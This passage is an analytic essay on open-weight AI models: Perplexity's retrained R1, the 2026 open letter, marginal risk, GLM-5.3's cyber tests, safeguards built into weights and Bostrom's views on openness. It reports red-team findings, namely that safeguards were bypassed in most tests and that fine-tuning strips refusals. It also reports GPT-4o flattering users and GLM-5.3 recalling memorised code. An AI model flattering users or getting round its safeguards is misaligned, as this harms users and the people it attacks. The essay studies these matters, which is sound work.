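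Perplexity calls R1 1776 "unbiased, accurate, and factual", but The Decoder reports that the company did not disclose the sources of the model's new answers. *DeepSeek for healthcare* gives one reason, a worry that DeepSeek could counter Perplexity's efforts. R1 1776's answers about Taiwan therefore reflect what Perplexity considers factual, and its users have to trust Perplexity much as R1's users had to trust DeepSeek. But they are better off than before, because they can compare the two models and retrain either.

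There is little sign that the retrained model changed DeepSeek's conduct. *DeepSeek for healthcare* found a trend towards more comprehensive censorship in its experiments. That makes sense if penalties from Chinese regulators would hurt DeepSeek more than losing foreign customers. Foreigners could use the retrained model instead, but that gave DeepSeek no reason to serve its Chinese users differently.

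### The case in the July 2026 letter

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, is the main public statement of the case for open weights. It urges American policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely and makes four main arguments.

The signatories first argue that open access lets start-ups, universities and public bodies build on an advanced model without training one or paying the highest prices for every task, and keep the most expensive models for problems that need them. They also expect competition among model developers and among suppliers of chips, cloud computing and applications. Finally, they want customers to have control, so that a business can keep its own data, adapt a model to its needs and avoid depending on one provider.

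The last argument is that open access keeps power over AI from concentrating. Relying on a few closed models leaves critical technology with a handful of providers. Attackers can breach those models, and the models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, with few alternatives to fall back on. For example, one employee's edit to Grok's system prompt changed the answers that everyone received. If thousands of organisations run their own copies of different models, no single edit can change the answers for all of them.

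The signatories admit that nobody can recall weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders against cyberattacks need capable models too. Anthropic, which did not sign, answered three days later that it had never sought a ban on open weights but feared their misuse.

The argument about power is the strongest of the four for stakeholders, because it doesn't depend on their being customers. The argument about control applies to the hospital but not to its patients. The signatories don't ask developers to disclose their aims or training data. They also compare open weights to open-source software. Huxiu's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the letter, calls this a false analogy, because nobody can read weights the way they read code. The signatories' actual argument is that outsiders can test open models.

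### Who signed

*Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the letter first appeared with 25 signatories, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among them. By 2 August it had 235, including OpenAI, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Google is also on the list.

Many of the signatories stand to gain. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips, Dell sells servers, and Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave rent out computers. When models are cheaper, customers have more to spend on running them. Start-ups that depend on cheap models would suffer if Washington cut off access to those models. Huxiu points out that one signatory, the American Innovators Network, is a lobbying group whose creation was led by Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which invest in start-ups and also signed separately. The letter doesn't mention China,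 although it came three days after the US Treasury Secretary accused Chinese developers of stealing from American models.

An argument can be sound even if the people who make it profit from it, but the signatories' interests help explain what they left out. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, complains that the industry's letters for openness and for safety point towards the same future. The Open Source Initiative, which doesn't sell chips, makes the argument about competition more bluntly in *Openness Made All of This Possible*. It tells companies to persuade customers that their products are worth a higher price, and not to ask the government to shut open models out of the American market.

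### Openness for countries and activists

Public-interest groups focus on people who buy very little AI. *Openness in AI development* (Giandana Gigena, 2026), from the digital rights organisation Access Now, presents projects meant to show that openness can increase people's agency over AI. *Open-source AI and the Choice Before Us*, by Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University, describes the dispute over open-source AI as being about who controls the assumptions inside AI systems. A health ministry could adapt an open model for its own epidemic-response platform without paying an annual licence fee, and a university could use one to train local experts.

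Marwala doesn't think openness is enough. Most leading models, open or closed, come from a few countries and reflect those countries' languages and priorities. A country that downloads models but lacks the skills and institutions to alter them will still depend on other people's decisions. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) makes the same point about a much richer region, warning that access alone doesn't let Europeans steer or replace the technology they rely on.

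Europeans who swap closed American models for Chinese open-weight ones become less dependent on their supplier, although the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* says they are merely exchanging one dependency for another. An American company can cut off a closed service tomorrow, but a Chinese company can't take back weights that Europeans already have. It can only stop releasing new ones, which would leave Europeans with a working model that slowly falls behind.

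### China's two aims

China's government could stop those releases. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) examines a speech of 17 July 2026 in which President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness". The second of Xi's four points was about keeping AI secure and controllable, so the speech was not the unqualified endorsement that some observers took it for. China's generative AI rules also give development and security equal emphasis, and Webster thinks the government has not decided how to balance the two.

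Openness has served China well so far. It has put Chinese models into products around the world, attracted investors and talent to start-ups, and challenged American companies' prices. It also suits developers who have too few chips to serve every user themselves.

Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* presents open weights as a tool for activists against authoritarian rule. Webster doubts that Chinese officials see this as much of a danger at home. People in China have to verify their identity to reach large audiences online, the best models can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and the released weights already have some political controls built in. Openness can coexist with control, since anyone may download R1, but unless they retrain it, it gives the government's answers about Taiwan. Open models may be more useful to activists elsewhere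 who have a rented server and face less surveillance.

### Those who own the computers

David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, who study the politics of technology, have made the best-known objection to the argument about power. They accept that open models let people examine, reuse and build on other people's work, but argue that this doesn't make the industry more equal, because a few large companies still own the computing power, the data and the main development tools. These companies can profit from openness, since outsiders improve the companies' technology for free and then rent the companies' machines to run it.

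R1 1776 has 671 billion parameters at two bytes each, or about 1.3 terabytes. Just holding it in memory takes 17 specialised chips with 80 gigabytes each. A patients' group would have to rent those chips from a company such as Microsoft or Amazon, both of which signed the letter.

Open weights remove one part of concentrated power, although the objection shows that they don't abolish it. A customer of a closed model depends on a single company for both the model and the machines, while the patients' group can choose among hosts that compete on price. The group might also need less computing power. DeepSeek released six smaller models trained on R1's output, which Naseh and colleagues ran on one to four chips. At most 0.3 per cent of their answers to the 10,030 questions were censored. The signatories ask policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, and some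 advocates of open models want governments to run public infrastructure for the same reason. Without such measures, the power to change a model will belong mainly to organisations like Perplexity.

### Four meanings of democratising AI

Companies often say that releasing a model democratises AI. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four things this can mean: letting more people use AI, letting more people develop it, sharing the profits, and giving more people influence over decisions about it. R1's release did a lot to widen use and development. It also spread the profits to some extent, because other companies could sell access to the model without paying DeepSeek. It gave nobody outside DeepSeek a say in how the company trained R1 or whether to release it.

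These goals can conflict. If the public decided that only licensed researchers should have a certain model, following its wishes would reduce access. Seger and colleagues hold that influence over decisions should come first, since wider use or development is good only if it serves the people it affects. Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, defended open releases by warning against a "centralised, unelected entity" in control of powerful technology. But Seger and colleagues observe that he did not address who should make the high-stakes decision of whether to release a model openly.

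Secrecy is also one company's decision, as a supporter of openness can reply, but the company can reverse it by releasing the weights if the public later asks. It can't take back weights it has already released.

### When each group has its own copy

Even if everyone could afford to retrain a model, they would still be affected by one another's versions. Suppose a landlords' federation and a tenants' union download the same model. The landlords train their copy to find tenants who will pay the most, and the union trains its copy to find grounds for challenging rent increases. Each copy serves its owner perfectly, but the two sides still disagree about a fair rent. A family looking for a flat has to deal with the landlords' copy whether or not it has one of its own.

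Separate copies work well where a choice mainly affects the people who make it. A hospital in Lisbon can have a model that writes in Portuguese without affecting a hospital in Oslo, and Seger and colleagues agree that communities can settle some questions locally. A union can retrain a model to advise its members on safe working speeds. But the employer's copy sets the pace of work in the warehouse, and the union can change that copy only through an agreement, a law or a shared body with authority over both sides. Seger and colleagues suggest assemblies of people drawn by lot. An assembly would need to know what each copy rewards, and the employer could keep that secret even if the original weights were public.

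## The risks of releasing model weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't choose who gets them. A union can retrain the model to advise its members, but people who want to commit fraud or break into hospitals' computers can retrain it too. This is the main argument against open weights, but it doesn't apply equally to all knowledge about AI. Knowing who pays for a system, what its training rewarded or how often it fails elderly patients would help a hacker very little.

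### What a developer gives up

A company that keeps a model on its own machines can repair or withdraw it. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to an earlier version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with the company's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which has over 3 million downloads a month. If gpt-oss had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but couldn't have made anyone install it or deleted the copies people already had.

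The developer also can no longer see how people use the model. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) explains that Anthropic automatically screens requests to Claude for signs of hacking or biological weapons and can close accounts. A developer can't screen requests to a model on somebody else's computer. It may never learn that people misused the model, which makes it hard to tell afterwards how much harm the release did.

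Releasing a model's weights also means losing most of the safeguards, such as training, filters and monitoring, that developers use to stop it from helping with harm. Anyone who runs the model can leave out external filters. Refusals learned in training last longer, but further training can remove them. Perplexity used this method to remove political censorship from DeepSeek-R1. Nobody yet knows how to make a model's refusals about weapons permanent while leaving its refusals about Taiwan removable.

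Some people already use open weights to do harm. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Modifying the largest models takes expertise and expensive hardware, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else to download. The framework's contributors work for Z.ai, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, or Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing. The framework adds that safeguards can weaken by accident when someone fine-tunes a model on harmless data. A hospital that adapts a model to write better Portuguese might unknowingly make it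 easier to misuse.

Closed models are not perfectly secure either. People trick them into answering forbidden questions, and criminals buy stolen access to them. Tse and colleagues note that the fine-tuning services some companies offer can also override a hosted model's safeguards. But when a company notices such abuse, it can close the account and fix the weakness for everyone.

### Marginal risk

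Since criminals have other tools, the danger of a release depends on what it adds. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what is already possible without it. Suppose criminals now make *N*₀ attempts a year to break into computer systems, and a share *p*₀ of them succeed. After the release they make *N*₁ attempts, and a share *p*₁ succeed. The release then adds

*N*₁*p*₁ − *N*₀*p*₀

break-ins a year.

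Suppose first that a release matches an existing open model, which criminals already use for 1,000 attempted break-ins a year, 4 per cent of them successful. If they make the same number of attempts with the new model, they still succeed 40 times, and the marginal risk is zero. The risk may be slightly higher if the new model is cheaper to run and criminals therefore make more attempts. With 1,100 attempts they would succeed 44 times, so the release would add four break-ins.

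Now suppose that the released model is the most capable open one, and that criminals never succeeded with any earlier tool. The same 1,000 attempts produce 40 break-ins, but this time the release accounts for all of them. A closed model with a success rate of 6 per cent doesn't change this if its safeguards keep criminals from using it. If criminals sometimes get past those safeguards and already manage 10 break-ins a year that way, the release adds 30. The right comparison is with the tools criminals can already use, which may be much worse than the best model in existence.

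A developer may reply that a rival will soon release an equally capable model. If the rival would have done so four months later, this release adds only four months of break-ins, or about 13. The reply is sometimes correct, but every developer can make it, and if many act on it, together they may bring the danger forward by years.

Comparing each model only with its predecessor creates a similar problem. If five successive releases each raise the success rate by one percentage point, each adds only 10 break-ins per 1,000 attempts, but together they add 50. According to Tse and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by Yoshua Bengio and many other researchers, warns that small increases in risk can add up this way. The report also says that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk.

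Tse and colleagues want the scrutiny of a release to depend on how capable the model is compared with the best closed models. Models well below them would need only light checks, while a model that surpassed them would need the most intensive testing, including an outside audit. They also argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because its developer has fewer ways to limit misuse after release.

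### What testers found in GLM-5.3

The gap in hacking ability between open and closed models was already shrinking by the summer of 2026. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, was four to seven months behind the best closed models. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, likewise judged GLM-5.2 about as capable in cybersecurity as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February. Barry's estimate for Epoch AI that October was somewhat longer, at six to seven months.

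Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company trained it specifically to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. On CyberGym, which tests how well models find known flaws, it scored 84.5 per cent, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai held the weights back for about two weeks while selected security partners tried the model, then published them under a permissive licence.

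On 29 September Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The tests compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to trusted defenders because of its hacking ability. They concern exploits, programs that use a flaw in other software to make it do something its makers never intended. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, sets out the figures.

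| Who ran the test | Task | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Build a complete exploit for a known flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic | Take full control of open-source programs (100 tasks) | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6%; GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6: 0% |
| Irregular, a security company | Carry out 13 multi-stage attacks on simulated networks | 3 completed at least once | Irregular's best result for an open-weight model |
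| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Develop exploit code | More than twice its predecessor's ability | GLM-5.2 |

On the first task, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12.2 per cent of attempts and Mythos Preview in 13.7 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. An attacker can choose among many targets, and at the 4 per cent success rate on the second task, someone who tried 17 programs would have an even chance of taking over at least one, assuming the attempts were independent. In another session, a researcher spent less than an hour over the course of a day directing GLM-5.3, which found several unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic ran all of these experiments in isolation.

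Fasano and colleagues also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, depending on the technique. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. The researchers concluded that Z.ai's lax safeguards significantly increase what malicious hackers can do, but acknowledged that the model can also benefit defenders.

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so independent results matter. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI had called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model twelve days before Anthropic's report. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios. Japan's AI safety institute published its evaluation on 30 October, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).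 All of these evaluations found a large advance over earlier open models.

There are reasons to read the scores cautiously. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, the model drew on code it remembered from training in about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular has seen closed models do the same. An attacker who used GLM-5.3 on a company's private software might do less well, because the model would have no memory of the original code. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that GLM-5.3 still trails leading models. Z.ai's published score on ExploitBench, the benchmark Anthropic used for Chrome, is also hard to compare with Anthropic's. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai pooled what the model achieved over three rounds and gave credit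 for partial progress, while Anthropic counted complete exploits.

Comparing GLM-5.3 with GLM-5.2 may also exaggerate the marginal risk. By August people could already download Kimi K3, which CAISI had found better than GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, with a score of 32 per cent on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 therefore added less to what criminals could already do with Kimi K3 than a rise from zero suggests. How much less is unclear without a score for Kimi K3 on the second task.

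Z.ai admitted in August that it would lose control of the weights once it released them. In the November framework, Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release because Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations, but they don't give the results. They also explain that restrictions on access stop working once the weights are public, which limits the value of staging. Z.ai had planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users, as Baptista and Chen reported, but it could enforce that only on its own service.

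Even so, a Concordia AI researcher told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of open weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* observes that both sides of the debate could cite the release, since an open model had become very good at hacking and its developer had taken precautions before publishing it.

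When Lambert replied to Anthropic on 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. According to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It is some evidence that releasing a capable model doesn't immediately lead to a wave of attacks. In June, a researcher quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) had said that many AI-made exploits then in circulation weren't very good, and that criminals' skill had not caught up with their ambitions. But a month is short, and victims rarely know which model an attacker used. The tests establish fairly well what GLM-5.3 can do, but its effect on crime is still unknown.

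Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which allowed Irregular to test the released version and find that it refused nothing. Such testing is a benefit of openness, but the finding came too late to affect the decision to publish. Z.ai's partners had the model for two weeks before release, and an independent tester with the same access could have found weak safeguards while Z.ai could still strengthen them.

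### Protections inside the weights

For a safeguard to survive the release of a model's weights, it has to be part of the weights. Researchers are trying several approaches.

| Protection | How it works | How well it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | The developer leaves out dangerous material, so the model never learns it | Best so far for whole scientific fields; poor for narrow topics and for attitudes such as refusing |
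| Tamper-resistant training | The developer trains the model so that its safeguards are harder to remove | Enough further training can undo it |
| Unlearning | The developer tries to erase dangerous knowledge after training | Often hides the knowledge without removing it |
| Separable modules | The developer confines some abilities to a part of the model that it can withhold | Researchers have shown it only at small scale |
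| Accompanying filters | The developer publishes a second model that screens requests and answers | Prevents accidents, but anyone can switch it off |

Filtering is the most promising of these because a user can't reactivate something the model never learned. Casper and colleagues describe research in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology. One method took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training, though it also discarded many harmless documents. But OpenAI's researchers found a form of filtering ineffective when they studied it in gpt-oss. Filtering also doesn't stop a user from supplying the missing information later, for instance by giving the model a textbook.

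Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, The Next Web reported in October 2026 in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, doubling the share of tasks it failed. But the previous model had scored 33, so the filtering cancelled only about a sixth of what would have been a 57.5-point improvement.

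One likely reason is that hacking is closely related to ordinary programming. A model that can find and repair an error in a program has most of the skill it needs to exploit one, even if its training data included no hacking manuals. Casper and colleagues regard it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones. The score of 81 per cent is also for the model as Moonshot released it. For misuse, the score after somebody has trained the model on the material Moonshot left out is more important.

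Z.ai's decision two months earlier also reduced the value of Moonshot's restraint. A criminal who finds Kimi K3.1 Pro too limited can download GLM-5.3. The security staff of a hospital that has built its defences around Kimi would lose some of the help they wanted, because the filtering reduces a model's abilities for everyone.

Casper and colleagues accept that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so tamper-resistant training aims only to make removing them expensive. This could still deter many criminals if removal cost nearly as much as training a new model. Current methods fall far short of this. Tse and colleagues report that a small amount of further training often defeats them, and that some evaluations have overstated their durability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers such methods promising but hard to make robust.

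Unlearning has similar weaknesses. Researchers have recovered supposedly erased knowledge with little effort, and if a model can learn from what it reads during a conversation, a user can give it the erased facts again.

Separable modules could in theory allow a model to be both open and safe. A developer would train a model with its knowledge of virology concentrated in one part, publish the rest, and let vetted laboratories use the whole model. A union or a bank would still have everything it needed. But researchers have not yet shown that this works in a model the size of GLM-5.3, where other parts may also contain related knowledge. Protection also matters more for larger models because, according to Tse and colleagues, removing the safeguards from a larger model increases its dangerous abilities more.

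### Amodei's case for testing instead of a ban

In July 2026, after reports that American officials might stop companies from using Chinese open-weight models, Anthropic published a statement by its chief executive, Amodei. Amodei opposes such a ban because anyone using the models for crime is unlikely to be a legitimate American business, so the ban would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping misuse. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Amodei also agrees with much of that month's open letter, and is closer to its signatories than the public argument suggested.

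The signatories say that open models make safeguards easier to develop, because many outsiders can look for faults. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. Both could be right, since openness may help research on safeguards while making any particular open model harder to protect. Cammarata's study of Qwen3-32B and the tests of R1's censorship needed public weights, and what researchers learn from such work can make other models safer. But the developer of an open model can't add a new safeguard to copies that people have already downloaded.

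Amodei's main proposal on misuse is to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. Testing would then show whether open models are more dangerous, so no government would have to decide this in advance.

Critics of a ban may not see mandatory testing as neutral. A mandatory test achieves little unless somebody can stop a model that fails, which amounts to a ban on that model. If the testers followed Tse and colleagues and set a lower threshold for open models, those models would also fail more often than closed ones of equal ability. The lower threshold may be justified, since a model is more dangerous when nobody can withdraw it, but it would still mainly affect developers that release their weights.

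The tests would also have to cover Chinese models. American law can't make Z.ai submit a model before publishing it, and once the weights are public, anyone in the world can download them. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and thinks limited cooperation is possible, because China also has reasons to fear biological weapons. Z.ai's two-week delay suggests that some Chinese developers would not object to testing in principle, though accepting a foreign government's verdict would be a much bigger step.

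Amodei's other two proposals are to stop selling advanced chips to China and to stop industrial-scale distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. His stated reason is to keep authoritarian governments from gaining permanent military superiority, and he says it doesn't matter for this purpose whether their models are open. Still, both measures would slow down the companies that publish the strongest open weights, and those companies compete with Anthropic. This commercial interest is a reason to check Anthropic's claims, as it is for the chip makers who signed the letter. Other testers have broadly confirmed Anthropic's findings about GLM-5.3's abilities.

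### Attackers and defenders in cybersecurity

Supporters of open weights often argue that defenders gain more than attackers. Many more people protect computers than attack them, and a defender who repairs a flaw closes it to every attacker. Tse and colleagues add that defenders can run an open model on their own machines, adapt it, and respond faster without depending on a few companies.

Axios reports that Hugging Face, which hosts most of the well-known open models, said it had used GLM-5.2 to deal with a security breach after American models declined to help. This is the company's own account, and Hugging Face benefits when people value open models. The account is still plausible. Someone who asks a model to analyse an attack has to show it the same code and ask many of the same questions as an attacker would, so a safeguard that can't tell them apart will sometimes refuse to help the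 victim.

The incident shows that defenders need models that will discuss attacks, but it doesn't show that everyone must have the weights. A closed model could have helped if its developer had already verified Hugging Face's security staff. Anthropic similarly gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But under this approach, the company decides who deserves access. A small hospital under attack may not be on the list, and it can't wait a week for approval.

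Finding a flaw is also only part of a defender's work. Suppose attackers need *A* days to find a particular flaw, and defenders need *D* days to find it and then *I* days to install the repair on every machine. The machines are exposed for

*D* + *I* − *A*

days, or not at all if the result is zero or less. Say that without AI attackers take 100 days, defenders take 60, and installation takes 30. The defenders finish on day 90, ten days before the attackers are ready. Now an open model makes both sides ten times as fast at finding flaws. Attackers need 10 days and defenders need 6, but installation still takes 30, so the machines are exposed for 26 days. The model helped both sides equally, and the defenders are worse off.

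The result depends on how fast people install repairs. A browser that updates itself overnight would stay safe in this example, because defenders would finish on day 7. A hospital with old equipment that it can't easily switch off might need months. Giving defenders the model two weeks early, as Z.ai did with its partners, would shorten the exposure from 26 days to 12, and giving it to them a month early would end the exposure. Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview several months before GLM-5.3 appeared, but defenders outside that programme had no head start.

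In the long run defenders may do better than the example suggests, because software contains a limited number of flaws and each repair is permanent. If AI finds most of the serious flaws within a few years and programmers use it to avoid making new ones, later attackers will have fewer to exploit. Open models would then be most dangerous in the first months after they acquire a new ability. For cybersecurity, the evidence therefore supports delaying a release more than it supports keeping weights closed permanently, provided that defenders use the delay to fix flaws.

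### Why biology needs a different answer

A delay of a few weeks would achieve very little against a biological attack. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model might quickly help someone use widely available materials to turn a virus into a weapon that could cause a pandemic, while a defence would take years even in the best case. His example of the best case is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines.

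The installation step in the earlier calculation takes far longer in biology than in computing, where a software update can go out overnight. Suppose it takes 60 days to design a vaccine and 700 to test it, manufacture it and vaccinate people. An AI system that cut the design time to 6 days would shorten the total by only about 7 per cent, and people who fell ill in the meantime might not recover.

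Attackers also face slow physical steps that require materials, equipment and laboratory skill. A model can advise on this work but can't do it for them. Society can make some of these steps harder, for example through the rules Tse and colleagues mention, which would require companies selling synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. These obstacles would protect people even if a model knew everything a virologist knows. But a more capable model might teach an amateur to get around them, and nobody can safely test whether it would.

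There is less public evidence about biological misuse than about hacking. A tester can let GLM-5.3 attack a simulated network and count its successes, but no responsible tester would let it build a virus. Researchers instead test what models know, and some have fine-tuned open-weight models for biological misuse to compare their capabilities with those of models already available. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. This finding concerns its safeguards and doesn't show how much its answers would help someone make a weapon.

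In biology, the possible harm is much greater than from a stolen database, so even a small probability can justify more caution. Fortunately, the most durable protection, filtering the training data, also seems to work better there. Dangerous virology is a distinct field that most users never ask about, while hacking draws on skills used throughout programming. A developer could filter out the virology and still publish a model that writes contracts, translates and repairs software. This would disadvantage a small group with good reasons for asking, such as the health ministry that wants to adapt an open model for its epidemic-response platform. The ministry would have to get the missing knowledge elsewhere, perhaps from a closed model whose developer was willing to trust it.

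## Publishing research methods

A developer who explains how to build a model can spread its abilities without releasing it. Research methods include ways to arrange a network's layers, select its data and reward its answers. Leaving virology out of one model's training data doesn't stop somebody else from training a model that includes it, and a cheaper training method lets more people do so. A published method can improve every model that any company trains afterwards, whereas rivals will soon overtake a single released model such as GLM-5.3. Methods are also harder to keep secret than models, because researchers who change employers take what they know with them.

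Stakeholders rarely need to know how a vendor made training efficient. The hospital's patients, for example, want to know whether the vendor rewarded its system for billing. People who demand that companies disclose their "algorithms" often want to know what a system was rewarded for, but the disclosure would also reveal how the company made training efficient.

### How much progress comes from methods

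Algorithmic progress means improvements in methods that let a developer reach the same ability with less computing power, or more ability with the same amount. In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published some of the company's internal measurements in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set new records, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and Kaplan credited rapid algorithmic progress (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, also attributed much of the recent gain in ability to better algorithms (自由時報, *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法*, 2026). California's SB 53 covers only developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a newcomer with the best methods might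 build a leading model without falling under the law.

After the first stage of training, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting unseen text, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of general ability and o3 scored 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to a training method, reinforcement learning. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained the model. Four months later, DeepSeek published its own method with R1, so any company could read it.

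Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less computing each year to reach a given ability. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years. A company with a thirty-sixth of the leader's computing power could then match today's model if it knew the new methods. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the annual factor at 16 to 60 for developers who are catching up, but a commenter on the essay's forum version objected that a few inefficient models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, produce most of that result. Neither estimate shows how much companies learned from publications and how much they worked out themselves.

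Publication also doesn't help everyone equally, because many methods improve efficiency mainly in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A technique might make a run of 10²⁰ operations only 1.1 times as efficient, but a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A university could gain almost nothing from a paper describing such a technique, while Moonshot or Meta could save most of the cost of its next model.

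### Bostrom's analysis

In 2017, when most leading laboratories still published routinely, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered these effects in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. Bostrom uses "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code and publishing algorithms and ideas promptly.

In the short run, publishing an idea lets more people use it, because ideas are easy to copy. Bostrom expected the benefit to be positive but small, since so much was already public.

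Over several years, openness also affects the incentive to do research. Companies might invest less if a rule forced them to share every discovery. But a company that shares a discovery still has a head start while others learn to copy it, and may sell something the discovery makes more valuable, as a chip maker does when better models become free. Talented researchers also prefer employers that let them publish. Bostrom concludes that the effect of a general rule is unclear, but that a single laboratory choosing to be more open probably speeds up progress.

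In the long run, Bostrom worries about the control problem, which is how to make a very advanced AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem, which is how to get the people who have such an AI to use it for the common good. Faster progress leaves less time to solve either. Openness may hurt safety in particular, because safety researchers already share most of their work and so gain less from further openness than other researchers. Bostrom considers this effect fairly weak and gives more weight to how openness changes the race between developers.

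Suppose a laboratory is eight months ahead of its nearest rival and needs six months to build and test a control for its new system. It can pause for six months and still be two months ahead. If it publishes its methods and its lead shrinks to two months, the same pause puts it four months behind. A smaller lead also makes it harder to adopt a safety measure that makes a system slower or less capable. More competitors make it more likely that one of them will be careless. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of going ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one does is 27 per cent with three competitors and 79 per cent with fifteen.

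A closer race makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of AI for itself, which is a clear political advantage, but it also makes it harder for everyone to agree on limits. Bostrom judges a closer race to be negative overall if the priority is avoiding catastrophe. Someone who mainly wants people alive today to enjoy the benefits of AI has more reason to favour openness.

Openness also lets outsiders help, and Bostrom thinks their help may be more valuable for safety than for performance. A team that overrates its system's abilities soon finds out when the system fails a test, but a team that overrates its system's safety may not find out until something goes wrong.

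Because these effects pull in different directions, Bostrom judges each kind of openness separately.

| What a developer shares | Main effects | Bostrom's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Spreads benefits quickly, but narrows the leader's margin | Good while very advanced AI is distant, risky when it is near |
| Safety techniques | Lets every developer use them and outsiders improve them | Good, if they don't reveal too much else |
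| Capabilities and forecasts | Lets society prepare, but may spur rivals on | Mixed |
| Goals, values and governance | Favours projects whose aims many people accept, and builds trust | Generally good |

Bostrom lists data as another form of openness but doesn't judge it separately. If everybody had the same algorithms, the main remaining advantages would be data and computing power, so sharing data would presumably make the race even closer.

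The table supports the stakeholders' side more than a general warning about openness would suggest. Premise 4 requires openness about a system's makers, aims, algorithms and data. Bostrom welcomes openness about aims and governance, and the risk comes mostly from publishing algorithms and code, which few stakeholders could use.

### Whether openness can lock in

A laboratory might try to get the benefits of both openness and secrecy by publishing its research now and stopping when AI becomes dangerous. But Bostrom points out that people who favour openness because it stops anyone from monopolising AI can't rely on a developer that keeps the option of ending it later.

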